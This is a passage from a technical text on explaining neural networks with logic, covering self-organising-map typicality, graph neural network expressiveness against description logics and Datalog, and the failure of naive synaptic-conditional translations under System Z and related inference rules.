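- TypeB ≡ PassengerTrain ⊔ LongFreightTrain

Together they entail TypeB(i₁), and none can be left out. The researchers looked for justifications for 1,000 images per main network. In 85.5% of cases for network A, every justification for the image used only correctly recognised concepts, compared with 94.2% for B and 90.6% for C.

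These figures measure whether the justification is true of the train, not whether the network used it. The definition of type B comes from the ontology, and the network could have learned a different rule that usually gives the same answer. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite acknowledge that their justifications are plausible but may not describe how the network reaches its output. All the images in this test showed trains of the relevant type, so it remains unclear how often the method would produce a convincing justification for a wrong classification.

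### Typicality as distance

Giordano and Theseider Dupré, with Valentina Gliozzi, also applied typicality to self-organising maps. A self-organising map is a grid of units, each with a list of weights as long as the input, so each unit's weights are a point in the input space. For each input, training finds the unit whose point is closest, called the best-matching unit, and moves the points of that unit and its neighbours on the grid closer to the input. As a result, similar inputs end up in nearby areas of the grid.

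After training, a category C is represented by the best-matching units of its known members. Giordano and colleagues use a measure by Gliozzi and Kim Plunkett, the relative distance of an input y from C:

rd(y, C) = (distance from y to the nearest unit of C) / (largest distance from a known member of C to its best-matching unit)

An input is a more typical C than another if its relative distance is smaller. It belongs to C if its relative distance is no greater than that of the furthest known member, which is 1 unless the denominator is 0.

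Suppose the category Horse has units at (1, 1) and (3, 1), and the known horses are (1, 3) and (4, 1). Their distances from their nearest units are 2 and 1, so the denominator is 2, the larger of the two. A new input (3, 2) is at distance 1 from the nearest unit, so its relative distance is 0.5 and it counts as a horse. The input (6, 1) is at distance 3, so its relative distance is 1.5 and it does not count. However, a single unusual member can widen the category. If another known horse were at distance 4 from its unit, with no new unit nearby, the relative distance of (6, 1) would fall to 0.75, and it would count as a horse too.

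The most typical members of a category are the points of its units, which have a relative distance of 0. When each category has its own typicality order, T(Penguin) ⊑ Bird holds if every unit of Penguin is within a relative distance of 1 from Bird. A typical penguin is a kind of average that may not match any real input. In a perceptron, by contrast, typical inputs can be extreme, and the most typical N₂₂, for example, is close to a corner of the input space.

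Bartoli and colleagues also describe a fuzzy version, which can be used to check whether typical penguins are birds to at least degree 0.8. Perceptrons interpreted this way can also be translated into a weighted knowledge base, but self-organising maps have no such translation.

### How the descriptions compare

| Method | Source of the description | Support | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DL-Learner on outputs | behaviour: which inputs get which output | exact for the given examples if a perfect solution exists, none beyond them | good, if the ontology uses familiar terms |
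| Concept induction for neurons | behaviour: activations of one neuron | statistical | good for "crosswalk", poor for a range of Gabor values |
| Mapping networks | behaviour: activations of many neurons | statistical for the concepts, logical for the step from concepts to output | good, including the reasoning |
| Self-organising maps | weights, used as points in the input space, and known members | exact for the chosen set of inputs | good for category names, but no reason why an input is typical |

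A weighted knowledge base has stronger support than these descriptions, but labels from concept induction would not make it reliably readable. If a solver proved that the typical members of some class strongly activate the fence neuron, those members still might not show fences, because many images without fences also activate that neuron.

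## Do graph neural networks match a description logic exactly?

Describing Michalski's trains requires a role, hasCar, because a train can have any number of cars. A perceptron has a fixed number of inputs, so its translation needs no roles. Graph neural networks are more like the train example because their input is a graph of any size, and the output for a node depends on the nodes around it. Some of these networks provably match a description logic under certain conditions.

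### One update step

Each node starts with a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes it. If the graph is a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. The vector can then have an entry for each chemical element, with 1 for the atom's own element and 0 for the rest. In each layer, the network adds up the vectors of a node's neighbours and uses the sum to update the node's own vector:

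new vector = f(C · own vector + A · sum of the neighbours' vectors + b)

Training sets the matrices C and A and the bias vector b, which are the same for every node. The activation function f applies to each entry separately. After the last layer, a classification function turns each node's vector into a yes-or-no answer.

In acetic acid, for example, one carbon is bonded to both oxygens and to the other carbon. Suppose the network computes a new entry for each atom by applying f(x) = min(max(0, x), 1), which cuts values off at 0 and 1, to the number of oxygen neighbours minus 1. For this carbon, the neighbours' oxygen entries add up to 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, so the new entry is f(2 − 1) = 1. The hydrogen bonded to an oxygen gets f(1 − 1) = 0, and atoms without oxygen neighbours get f(0 − 1) = 0. An atom with three oxygen neighbours would also get 1, so the entry is 1 exactly when at least two neighbours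 are oxygen. To test for at least n oxygen neighbours, the network would use a bias of 1 − n instead of −1.

A network that applies the same weights to every neighbour and sums their entries can count neighbours of a given kind, regardless of their order. Description logic expresses such a count with a concept like ≥2 bond.Oxygen, the set of individuals with bonds to at least two oxygens. The logic ALCQ, which is essentially the same as graded modal logic, adds these number restrictions to ALC. If a network takes the maximum of the neighbours' entries instead of their sum, it can detect that some neighbour is an oxygen but not how many are. The corresponding concept is then ∃bond.Oxygen, which ALC can already express.

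### A network for one concept

Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues (2020), in *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, give a recipe that turns any ALCQ concept into a network. The vector has one entry for each part of the concept. For Carbon ⊓ ≥2 bond.Oxygen, there are four:

| Entry | Part of the concept | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carbon | own entry 1 |
| 2 | Oxygen | own entry 2 |
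| 3 | ≥2 bond.Oxygen | f(sum of neighbours' entry 2 − 1) |
| 4 | Carbon ⊓ ≥2 bond.Oxygen | f(own entry 1 + own entry 3 − 1) |

In acetic acid, the vectors develop like this:

| Atom | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon with two oxygen neighbours | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 1) |
| Other carbon | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Each oxygen | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
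| Each hydrogen | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

The classification function returns the last entry, which is 1 only for the right carbon. The recipe uses four layers, one for each part, but the entries stop changing after the second layer. For a negated concept ¬D, the new value is f(1 − x), where x is the node's own entry for D.

Concepts with nested restrictions need information from further away. The acidic hydrogen in acetic acid belongs to the concept Hydrogen ⊓ ≥1 bond.(Oxygen ⊓ ≥1 bond.(Carbon ⊓ ≥2 bond.Oxygen)). A network needs at least three layers to recognise it, because the second oxygen is three bonds away from the hydrogen.

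### Why a list of propositions is not enough

A propositional version of ≥2 bond.Oxygen would need a separate proposition for each neighbour, such as "the first neighbour is an oxygen". For a node with four neighbours, "at least two" then means that at least one of the six possible pairs consists of two oxygens. This would be enough for the carbon atoms in ordinary molecules, which have at most four neighbours. Social networks and citation graphs have no such limit. A formula for 100 neighbours would have to list 4,950 pairs, and it would still miss the 101st neighbour of a larger node.

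Introducing a single proposition for "has at least two oxygen neighbours" would not solve this problem, because deriving it from the neighbours' elements in propositional logic would still require formulas that mention each neighbour. The concept ≥2 bond.Oxygen avoids the problem because the role "bond" covers any number of neighbours.

### The theorem and its conditions

Barceló and colleagues prove that a network of this kind can compute a first-order property of nodes if and only if graded modal logic can express that property. The theorem has four conditions:

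- The graphs are undirected, and each node has one colour from a finite list. In description logic terms, there is a single role, which is symmetric.
- The network has a fixed number of layers, and each layer uses only a node's own vector and those of its neighbours.
- The network has to agree with the property at every node of every graph.
- First-order logic can define the property.

The recipe above proves one direction. The other direction holds regardless of which functions the network uses to combine vectors. In a triangle and a hexagon made only of carbon atoms, every atom has two carbon neighbours, so all atoms have the same vector after every layer. No such network can therefore compute "belongs to a triangle", although first-order logic can define it. More generally, a network cannot distinguish two nodes if exploring the graph from each of them gives the same tree of colours. A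 theorem by Martin Otto then implies that any first-order property that never distinguishes such nodes is expressible in graded modal logic.

The network also cannot determine whether the graph contains a blue node, since that node may be too far away or in a disconnected part. Barceló and colleagues solve this with readouts, which add a summary of all nodes to each layer. Networks with readouts can compute every property in FOC₂, the fragment of first-order logic with two variables and counting. *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2* (2025) showed that they can also compute first-order properties outside this fragment, which had been an open question.

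The fourth condition matters most for translating trained networks. *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a node with twice as many neighbours labelled P₁ as neighbours labelled P₂. Graded modal logic cannot express this property, but a two-layer network can compute it. If a node has n₁ neighbours labelled P₁ and n₂ labelled P₂, the first layer computes p = f(n₁ − 2n₂) and q = f(2n₂ − n₁), and the second computes f(1 − p − q), which is 1 only if n₁ = 2n₂. So some networks have no equivalent ALCQ concept, although every ALCQ concept has an equivalent network. To apply the theorem to a trained network, we would first have to know that the network computes a first-order property.

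### Other networks and their logics

One way to close this gap is to use a richer logic. *A Modal Logic for Explaining some Graph Neural Networks* (2023) introduces K#, an extension of graded modal logic that can represent networks that use sums, the cut-off function f and a linear classification function. Both networks above are of this kind. *Unifying approach to uniform expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026) describes such results as adding mild forms of arithmetic to the logic.

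Another way to get an exact match is to restrict the network. If its aggregation ignores repetitions beyond a fixed number, it can no longer compare n₁ with 2n₂ for large neighbourhoods. *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic* (2025) matches such bounded networks with several modal logics and two-variable fragments, depending on whether the layers use only neighbours or other nodes too. *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* (2026) reports that networks that aggregate with the maximum instead of the sum match plain modal logic, and that this match does not depend on first-order definability.

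Recurrent graph networks repeat their update without a fixed limit, so information can travel any distance. In *Logical Characterizations of Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Reals and Floats*, Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2024) found an exact logical match for two versions, one using real numbers and the other using floating-point numbers, the finite-precision numbers computers use.

| Network | Logic | Match |
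|---|---|---|
| Fixed layers, neighbours only | graded modal logic, or ALCQ | for first-order properties |
| Fixed layers, maximum | modal logic, or ALC | exact |
| Fixed layers with readouts | FOC₂ | the network can express more |
| Bounded | modal logics and two-variable fragments | exact |
| Recurrent, floating-point numbers | rule-based modal logic with counting | exact |
| Recurrent, real numbers | infinitary modal logic with counting | exact |

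Infinitary logic allows infinitely long formulas, which can't be written down in a knowledge base. The floating-point version has finite rules and is closer to what computers run. It is weaker in general, but both versions express the same properties among those definable in monadic second-order logic, which extends first-order logic with statements about sets of nodes.

*Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Wałęga and Grau, 2026) starts from a network's behaviour instead of its architecture. For example, if a yes answer always stays yes when the graph gains nodes, edges or labels, or when nodes merge, the network matches existential-positive modal logic, which has no negation or counting. If additions preserve a yes but merging nodes may not, the matching logic also includes counting.

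### From trained networks to rules

Training may not find a network that computes a property exactly, even when a theorem shows that one exists. Barceló and colleagues trained networks on 5,000 random graphs to recognise a property defined by counting non-neighbours in three nested steps. A network with readouts can compute this property exactly, but the trained three-layer network reached 81.7% accuracy on the training graphs and 74.8% on larger graphs, where guessing would give about 50%. Adding layers did not help significantly.

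For a trained network, we therefore need to extract rules from its actual weights. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, in *Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs*, do this with Datalog, a language of if–then rules. A knowledge graph is a set of facts, for example that Dostoevsky is the author of *The Idiot*. One of their rules recommends books:

Author(x, y₁) ∧ Author(x, y₂) ∧ Likes(y₁) → Recommend(y₂)

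If the user likes one book by an author, the rule recommends every book by that author. Author works like a role because it relates two things, and Likes and Recommend work like concepts.

Their monotonic networks take the maximum over neighbours, have no negative weights (though biases can be negative) and use activation and classification functions that never decrease. As a result, new facts can never invalidate a conclusion, and neither can merging two individuals into one. This makes it easy to check a rule:

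1. Replace each variable with a different new name. The example becomes Author(a, b), Author(a, c) and Likes(b).
2. Run the network on these facts alone.
3. If the output contains Recommend(c), the network agrees with the rule on every dataset.

Any dataset to which the rule applies contains these three facts, though the individuals may have different names and some may be the same individual. Any other facts in the dataset cannot remove the conclusion. A single run therefore proves a claim about infinitely many datasets, whereas some proofs for the emotion perceptron took hours.

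Tena Cucala and colleagues also prove that a finite set of such rules derives exactly the same facts as the network, but finding all the rules can take too much computation.

*On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (2023), by the same group, extended the result to sums. Finite rules can capture a sum over any number of neighbours because a limited number of them is enough to settle the answer. Suppose the network outputs yes when a value reaches 1, each relevant neighbour adds at least 0.5 and the bias is −1. Four neighbours are enough, because 4 · 0.5 − 1 = 1, and without negative weights no further neighbour can turn the yes into a no. The rules therefore only have to count up to four, using conditions that require the neighbours to be different from one another.

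The group shows how to compute these rules in principle but has no practical method yet. Even without counting, their upper bound on the number of possible conditions is about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ for one relation, two labels, a depth of two and at most four neighbours per variable. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) extends the approach to networks that use a scoring function to predict missing relations.

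### Accurate networks without sound rules

Most networks used in practice have negative weights. In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) examined R-GCN, a popular network for completing knowledge graphs. They looked for outputs that additional facts can lower without limit. Suppose the network predicts a fact if its score is at least 0.5, the fact has a score of 3, and each extra neighbour of a certain kind lowers the score by 0.01. With 251 such neighbours, the score is 0.49 and the network no longer predicts the fact. No Datalog rule with that conclusion is sound for the network, because we can always add enough neighbours to the facts that trigger the rule to prevent the prediction.

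To test this under favourable conditions, the researchers used known rules, such as "if R(x, y), then S(x, y)", to add facts to two existing knowledge graphs. They trained two-layer networks and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. For comparison, they also trained a monotonic version by setting negative weights to 0 after every training step. The last row of the table also includes rules with a negated condition, which Datalog without negation cannot express. The soundness columns cover only the rules without negation.

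| Data | Accuracy, R-GCN | Accuracy, monotonic | Known rules sound, R-GCN | Known rules sound, monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet, hierarchy | 98.87% | 98.75% | 0% | 100% |
| WordNet, hierarchy with many more derived facts | 99.66% | 99.67% | 0% | 98% |
| Freebase, hierarchy | 92.21% | 97.47% | 0% | 54.05% |
| Freebase, symmetry | 94.03% | 98.11% | 0% | 91.4% |
| WordNet, hierarchy and negated rules | 89.0% | 66.87% | 0% | 52% |

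Adding facts could lower every output of the standard R-GCNs without limit, so these networks had no sound Datalog rules, even at 99.66% accuracy. The monotonic version was about as accurate as the standard one or better on data without negated rules, but its accuracy was 22 percentage points lower on the mixed data. A compromise that sets small weights to 0 until more than half of the outputs are monotonic reached 69.59% accuracy on the mixed data, and 30% of the known rules were sound for it.

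Soundness is a strict standard because a rule has to hold on every possible dataset. A node with 251 neighbours of the wrong kind may never occur in practice, and Morris and colleagues suggest relaxed definitions of soundness for future work. Their result also covers only Datalog without negation. Rules without negation cannot express the exception for 251 neighbours, but ALCQ can express "fewer than 251 neighbours of this kind" as ¬(≥251 r.C).

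## What does the naive propositional translation do, and where does it go wrong?

A perceptron has a fixed number of neurons, so propositional rules can mention every one, although they cannot count neighbours in graphs of arbitrary size. The naive translation turns each connection into one conditional, which Wilhelm and colleagues call a synaptic conditional.

### One conditional for each connection

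In Giordano and Theseider Dupré's scheme, the connection from N₁₁ to N₂₂ gives the inclusion T(N₂₂) ⊑ N₁₁ with weight 1.46. The corresponding conditional is (N₁₁|N₂₂), meaning "if N₂₂ is active, then usually N₁₁ is active". A negative weight negates the conclusion, so the connection from N₁₂ to N₂₂, with weight −0.14, gives (¬N₁₂|N₂₂). A connection of weight 0 gives no conditional.

A ranking function has to accept every conditional in the belief base, including one that comes from a weight as small as −0.09, whereas a weighted inclusion may be false in a model.

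These conditionals run backward, from a neuron to its parents, like the original inclusions. Wilhelm and colleagues also define a forward version, from a parent to its children, which gives (N₂₂|N₁₁) and (¬N₂₂|N₁₂). We can use backward conditionals to infer likely causes from an effect, and forward ones to predict effects. For example, if all we know is that a parent with a positive weight is active, it is plausible that the neuron is active too. All of a network's backward conditionals form its backward synaptic belief base, and all the forward ones form its forward synaptic belief base.

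The running network has 18 connections, so each base has 18 conditionals. This is the backward base:

| If this neuron is active | then usually | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| N₁₀ | ¬N₀₀ | N₀₁ | ¬N₀₂ |
| N₁₁ | N₀₀ | N₀₁ | ¬N₀₂ |
| N₁₂ | ¬N₀₀ | N₀₁ | N₀₂ |
| N₂₀ | N₁₀ | ¬N₁₁ | N₁₂ |
| N₂₁ | ¬N₁₀ | N₁₁ | ¬N₁₂ |
| N₂₂ | N₁₀ | N₁₁ | ¬N₁₂ |

And this is the forward base:

| If this neuron is active | then usually | | |
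|---|---|---|---|
| N₀₀ | ¬N₁₀ | N₁₁ | ¬N₁₂ |
| N₀₁ | N₁₀ | N₁₁ | N₁₂ |
| N₀₂ | ¬N₁₀ | ¬N₁₁ | N₁₂ |
| N₁₀ | N₂₀ | ¬N₂₁ | N₂₂ |
| N₁₁ | ¬N₂₀ | N₂₁ | N₂₂ |
| N₁₂ | N₂₀ | ¬N₂₁ | ¬N₂₂ |

The forward table keeps only the signs of the network's weights. In the row for N₀₂, ¬N₁₁ comes from a weight of −0.09 and N₁₂ from a weight of 1.96, but the translation does not distinguish the two conditionals by strength.

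Reasoning with such a base takes little computation. *Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and causal modeling* (Goldszmidt and Pearl, 1996) shows that the number of logical tests needed to sort the conditionals for System Z grows at most with the square of the number of conditionals. Each test is easy here because a synaptic conditional only requires "if A, then B" or "not both A and B".

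### Why each base is consistent

Wilhelm and colleagues prove that each belief base is consistent for every multilayer perceptron, even though several rows of the tables seem to contradict each other. For example, N₂₂ calls for both N₁₀ and N₁₁, but N₁₀ calls for an inactive N₀₀ and N₁₁ for an active one. The proof uses the fact that a belief base is consistent exactly when its conditionals can be divided into ordered groups so that each conditional is tolerated by its own group and all later groups together.

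For the backward base, the groups follow the layers of the network. The conditionals that start from the first hidden layer form the first group, those that start from the next layer form the second, and so on. Take any neuron N that has parents, and build a possible world like this:

1. Make N active.
2. Give each parent of N the state that N's conditionals call for.
3. Make all other neurons in N's layer, and all neurons in later layers, inactive.

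The three steps concern different neurons, so they cannot conflict. The resulting world verifies all of N's conditionals. Every other conditional in the same group or a later one starts from inactive neurons, so it does not apply. For N₂₂, the world has N₁₀ and N₁₁ active and N₁₂, N₂₀ and N₂₁ inactive. The conditionals of N₁₀ and N₁₁ conflict over N₀₀, but they belong to the earlier group and no longer count. The proof for the forward base is the same with the order of the groups reversed.

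This proof does not depend on the signs of the network's weights. If we reversed every sign, the resulting base would also be consistent, so consistency is no evidence that the conditionals describe the network.

The proof also requires a separate base for each direction. Merging the two bases for the running network produces an inconsistent one. In the merged base, two neurons joined by a positive connection must be in the same state, and two joined by a negative connection cannot both be active. N₀₁ has positive connections to all three hidden neurons, so any active neuron leads, through at most two positive connections, to an active N₀₁. For example, N₀₀ requires N₁₁, which requires N₀₁. But N₀₁ requires both N₁₀ and N₁₁, and N₁₁ requires N₀₀ to be active while N₁₀ requires it to be inactive. Every world with an active neuron therefore violates some conditional. A world can verify a conditional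 only if it has an active neuron, so the merged base tolerates none of its conditionals.

### What the two bases conclude about N₂₂

Wilhelm and colleagues test both bases on the input (0.9, 0.8, 0.1), for which the network gives N₂₂ an output of 0.844. At τ = 0.3, this input translates to the formula N₀₀ ∧ N₀₁ ∧ ¬N₀₂. If a base matched the network, System Z would rank this formula lower in conjunction with N₂₂ than with ¬N₂₂.

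In the backward base, it is the other way round:

| | Most plausible world with N₂₂ active | A most plausible world with N₂₂ inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons | N₁₀ and N₁₁ active, N₁₂ inactive | all inactive |
| Other outputs | inactive | inactive |
| Conditionals broken | (¬N₀₀\|N₁₀) | none |
| Rank | 1 | 0 |

If N₂₂ is active, a world can avoid violating N₂₂'s conditionals only if N₁₀ is also active. But N₁₀'s conditionals then require N₀₀ to be inactive, and the input makes it active. If N₂₂ and the hidden neurons are all inactive, none of the 18 conditionals applies, so none is violated. The backward base therefore yields an inactive N₂₂, the opposite of the network's output.

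The forward base is in trouble before it reaches the outputs. N₀₀ calls for N₁₀ and N₁₂ to be inactive, while N₀₁ calls for both to be active, so every world with this input pattern breaks at least two conditionals and has a rank of at least 1. These are two worlds that have exactly this rank:

| | N₂₂ active | N₂₂ inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons | all active | all active |
| Other outputs | N₂₀ active, N₂₁ inactive | N₂₀ active, N₂₁ inactive |
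| Broken between inputs and hidden neurons | (¬N₁₀\|N₀₀), (¬N₁₂\|N₀₀) | (¬N₁₀\|N₀₀), (¬N₁₂\|N₀₀) |
| Broken for N₂₀ and N₂₁ | (¬N₂₀\|N₁₁), (N₂₁\|N₁₁) | (¬N₂₀\|N₁₁), (N₂₁\|N₁₁) |
| Broken for N₂₂ | (¬N₂₂\|N₁₂) | (N₂₂\|N₁₀), (N₂₂\|N₁₁) |
| Rank | 1 | 1 |

The ranks are equal, so nothing about N₂₂ follows from the forward base. For this input, the forward base is incomplete and the backward base is unsound.

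### How many System Z layers are there?

Wilhelm and colleagues report that each base forms a single System Z layer, which would mean that each base tolerates all of its conditionals. Checking the conditionals one by one, however, gives two layers for each base.

In the backward base, a world verifies (N₁₀|N₂₂) only if N₂₂ and N₁₀ are both active. To avoid falsifying (N₁₁|N₂₂), N₁₁ must also be active. But N₁₀ and N₁₁ require opposite values of N₀₀, so the world falsifies either (¬N₀₀|N₁₀) or (N₀₀|N₁₁). The full base therefore does not tolerate (N₁₀|N₂₂), and the same argument excludes N₂₂'s other two conditionals from layer 0. N₂₀'s conditionals are also excluded, because N₂₀ requires N₁₀ and N₁₂ to be active, and these require opposite values of N₀₂. N₂₁ requires only one active hidden neuron, N₁₁, so its conditionals are tolerated.

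In the forward base, only N₀₁ causes a problem. It activates all three hidden neurons, which disagree about every output.

| Base | Layer 0 | Layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Backward | 12 conditionals, starting from N₁₀, N₁₁, N₁₂ and N₂₁ | 6 conditionals, starting from N₂₀ and N₂₂ |
| Forward | 15 conditionals, starting from N₀₀, N₀₂, N₁₀, N₁₁ and N₁₂ | 3 conditionals, starting from N₀₁ |

These layers also differ from the groups in the consistency proof, which contain nine conditionals each. The two can differ because a consistency proof may use any suitable arrangement, while System Z puts as many conditionals as possible into each layer, starting with layer 0. Komo and Beierle point out that this makes the System Z arrangement unique.

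A single layer would also contradict a result by Goldszmidt and Pearl, who prove that the System Z ranking of a consistent base accepts every conditional in that base. With one layer, every world would have rank 0 or 1. Every world where N₂₂ is active violates some conditional in the backward base, so all these worlds would have rank 1, whether or not N₁₀ is active. The ranking would then fail to accept (N₁₀|N₂₂), which is in the base. Likewise, a single layer for the forward base would fail to accept (N₁₀|N₀₁).

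The correction does not change the ranks in the paper's example. In the backward base, the world with N₂₂ active breaks only one conditional, (¬N₀₀|N₁₀), which is in layer 0. In the forward base, all the conditionals that the two worlds above break are also in layer 0.

The layers do matter for other questions. Suppose we add the fact that N₂₂ is active to the input pattern and use the backward base to infer the state of N₁₀. With a single layer, an active and an inactive N₁₀ would both have rank 1. With two layers, an active N₁₀ has rank 1 and an inactive one has rank 2, because an inactive N₁₀ breaks (N₁₀|N₂₂) in layer 1. The base therefore implies that N₁₀ is active. But in the network, the weighted sum at N₁₀ stays between −0.682 and 0.341 for all inputs with this pattern, so N₁₀ is always ambiguous, and the correct layers make the backward base slightly worse here.

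### The other input patterns

One bad answer could be an accident of the chosen input. Three inputs, each active or inactive, give only eight patterns, so we can compare both bases' conclusions with the network's output for every pattern. The last column gives the network's output when each active input is 1 and each inactive input is 0.

| Active inputs | Backward base on N₂₂ | Forward base on N₂₂ | N₂₂ in the network |
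|---|---|---|---|
| none | inactive | no conclusion | 0.788 |
| N₀₀ | inactive | active | 0.781 |
| N₀₁ | inactive | no conclusion | 0.875 |
| N₀₂ | inactive | inactive | 0.721 |
| N₀₀, N₀₁ | inactive | no conclusion | 0.860 |
| N₀₀, N₀₂ | inactive | no conclusion | 0.737 |
| N₀₁, N₀₂ | inactive | no conclusion | 0.834 |
| N₀₀, N₀₁, N₀₂ | inactive | no conclusion | 0.812 |

At τ = 0.3, the network activates N₂₂ in all eight cases, and also for every other input with values between 0 and 1. Raising N₀₁ always raises the output of N₂₂, and raising N₀₂ always lowers it, so the output is lowest where N₀₁ is 0 and N₀₂ is 1. With those values, the weighted sum at N₂₂ stays between about 0.950 and 1.032 as N₀₀ goes from 0 to 1, and 0.847 is enough for activation. The network therefore assigns every input to the class of N₂₂, which is unusual for a classifier but makes this part of its behavior easy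 to describe correctly.

Each possible world is supposed to represent the inputs that put the neurons into the corresponding states. In the backward base's ranking, the most plausible worlds, those of rank 0, all have N₂₂ inactive. No input leaves N₂₂ inactive, so none of these worlds represents any input.

Part of this failure occurs whatever the weights are. No backward conditional starts from an input neuron, so for any input pattern, a world in which all hidden and output neurons are inactive violates no conditional and has rank 0. A world with an active output can never have a lower rank, so a backward synaptic base with System Z cannot assign any input of any multilayer perceptron to any class. It can only imply that the input does not belong to a class, or leave the question open.

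The forward base can assign inputs to classes, and it does so correctly for N₂₂ when only N₀₀ is active. But it is not sound either. When only N₀₂ is active, the conditionals imply that N₁₂ is active and that N₁₀ and N₁₁ are inactive, and therefore that N₂₂ is inactive. In the network, however, N₁₀ and N₁₁ still output 0.287 and 0.478 for this input, (0, 0, 1). Together they add 1.073 to the sum at N₂₂, while N₁₂ subtracts only 0.123.

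The forward base also draws conclusions about the other outputs only for these two patterns. If only N₀₀ is active, it concludes that N₂₀ is inactive and N₂₁ is active. If only N₀₂ is active, it concludes that N₂₀ is active and N₂₁ is inactive. But the network leaves both neurons ambiguous for the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). So five of the forward base's six conclusions about outputs are unsound. For the remaining patterns with at least one active input, the base's conditionals conflict, and System Z gives both answers rank 1.

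The backward base also describes the network poorly from outputs to inputs, the direction its conditionals are meant for. It contains (N₁₀|N₂₂), "if N₂₂ is active, then usually N₁₀ is active". N₂₂ is active for every input, but N₁₀ needs a high N₀₁ and low values of the other two inputs to reach 0.7. If we drew the three inputs uniformly at random between 0 and 1, N₁₀ would be active only about 0.7% of the time. "Usually" in a ranking function refers to plausibility, which need not match the frequency in such a sample, but it is hard to see why an active N₁₀ would be the plausible case here.

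## Which lost information causes the failure, and can another inference rule make up for it?

The naive translation could fail because synaptic conditionals keep only the sign of each weight, or because System Z ranks a world only by the worst conditional it breaks. If System Z alone caused the failure, a different inference rule would give the right answers from the same conditionals.

### Adding up the broken conditionals

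When N₀₀ and N₀₁ are both active, their conflict over the hidden neurons gives every world in the forward base a rank of at least 1. Breaking more conditionals in layer 0 then costs nothing, so the conditionals about N₂₂ have no effect and System Z cannot decide between an active and an inactive N₂₂. Four other rules do take the further violations into account:

- Counting ranks a world by the number of conditionals it breaks.
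- Lexicographic closure, by Daniel Lehmann, counts separately in each System Z layer and compares the highest layer first.
- A c-representation, an idea of Kern-Isberner's, gives each conditional a penalty and adds up the penalties of the broken ones. The penalties must be large enough for the resulting ranking to accept every conditional in the base.
- Penalty logic, which Gadi Pinkas developed in the early 1990s, also adds up penalties, but the user chooses them. Here, each conditional gets the absolute value of its connection's weight.

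A c-representation avoids the drowning problem because a flightless penguin without wings gets one more penalty than a flightless penguin with wings. The penalties come from the conditionals, not from the network's weights. For the forward base, a penalty of 1 is enough for the 15 conditionals that do not start from N₀₁. The three that do can have penalties of 2 for N₁₀, 3 for N₁₁ and 2 for N₁₂.

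Wilhelm and colleagues calculate only System Z ranks and mention lexicographic closure and c-representations as future work. The other figures below are additional calculations from their example. Each cell gives one number for the best world in which the output is active and one for the best world in which it is inactive, and the world with the lower number is preferred. For lexicographic closure, the numbers count violations in layer 0, because the best worlds violate nothing in layer 1.

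| Rule | N₂₂ | N₂₀ | N₂₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| System Z | 1 v 1 | 1 v 1 | 1 v 1 |
| Counting | 2 v 3 | 3 v 2 | 2 v 3 |
| Lexicographic closure | 5 v 6 | 5 v 6 | 6 v 5 |
| c-representation | 4 v 5 | 5 v 4 | 4 v 5 |
| Weights as penalties | 1.50 v 2.96 | 2.69 v 1.50 | 1.50 v 2.65 |
| Network, input (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.844, active | 0.454, ambiguous | 0.479, ambiguous |

If the weights are treated as penalties, the best world has N₁₁, N₂₁ and N₂₂ active and the other hidden and output neurons inactive. It violates two conditionals, (N₁₀|N₀₁) and (N₁₂|N₀₁), for a total penalty of 1.23 + 0.27 = 1.50. Making N₂₂ inactive also violates (N₂₂|N₁₁), which adds 1.46 and raises the total to 2.96.

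All four alternatives give the correct answer for N₂₂, so System Z is responsible for the missing answer. But they also draw conclusions about N₂₀ and N₂₁, which the network leaves ambiguous, whereas System Z drew no false conclusions for this input. Lexicographic closure contradicts the other three on both N₂₀ and N₂₁.

N₂₂ is active for every input to the network, so we can also test the rules on all eight input patterns. A dash means that a rule yields no conclusion about N₂₂.

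| Active inputs | System Z | Counting | Lexicographic | c-representation | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | – | – | – |
| N₀₀ | active | active | active | active | active |
| N₀₁ | – | – | active | active | active |
| N₀₂ | inactive | inactive | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| N₀₀, N₀₁ | – | active | active | active | active |
| N₀₀, N₀₂ | – | – | – | – | inactive |
| N₀₁, N₀₂ | – | inactive | active | – | active |
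| N₀₀, N₀₁, N₀₂ | – | – | active | active | active |

Lexicographic closure does best here, with five correct conclusions and one wrong, compared with five correct and two wrong for the weights. This is weak evidence for either, since a rule that always answered "active" would get all eight right.

The error for N₀₂ comes from the base itself. When only N₀₂ is active, exactly one world breaks no conditional, and N₂₂ is inactive in it. Any rule that ranks worlds by positive penalties for broken conditionals must rank that world first.

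The backward base has a world like this for every input pattern. For the test input, the penalty is at least 1 by counting and 1.27 by weight if N₂₂ is active, and 0 if it is inactive. Changing the penalties cannot correct this.

### Two neurons with the same conditionals

A more general argument does not depend on penalties. Take two logistic neurons, each with parents P₁ and P₂ and no bias:

| | Weight of P₁ | Weight of P₂ | Output when both parents are 1 |
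|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | +4 | −1 | φ(3) ≈ 0.95 |
| Neuron B | +1 | −4 | φ(−3) ≈ 0.05 |

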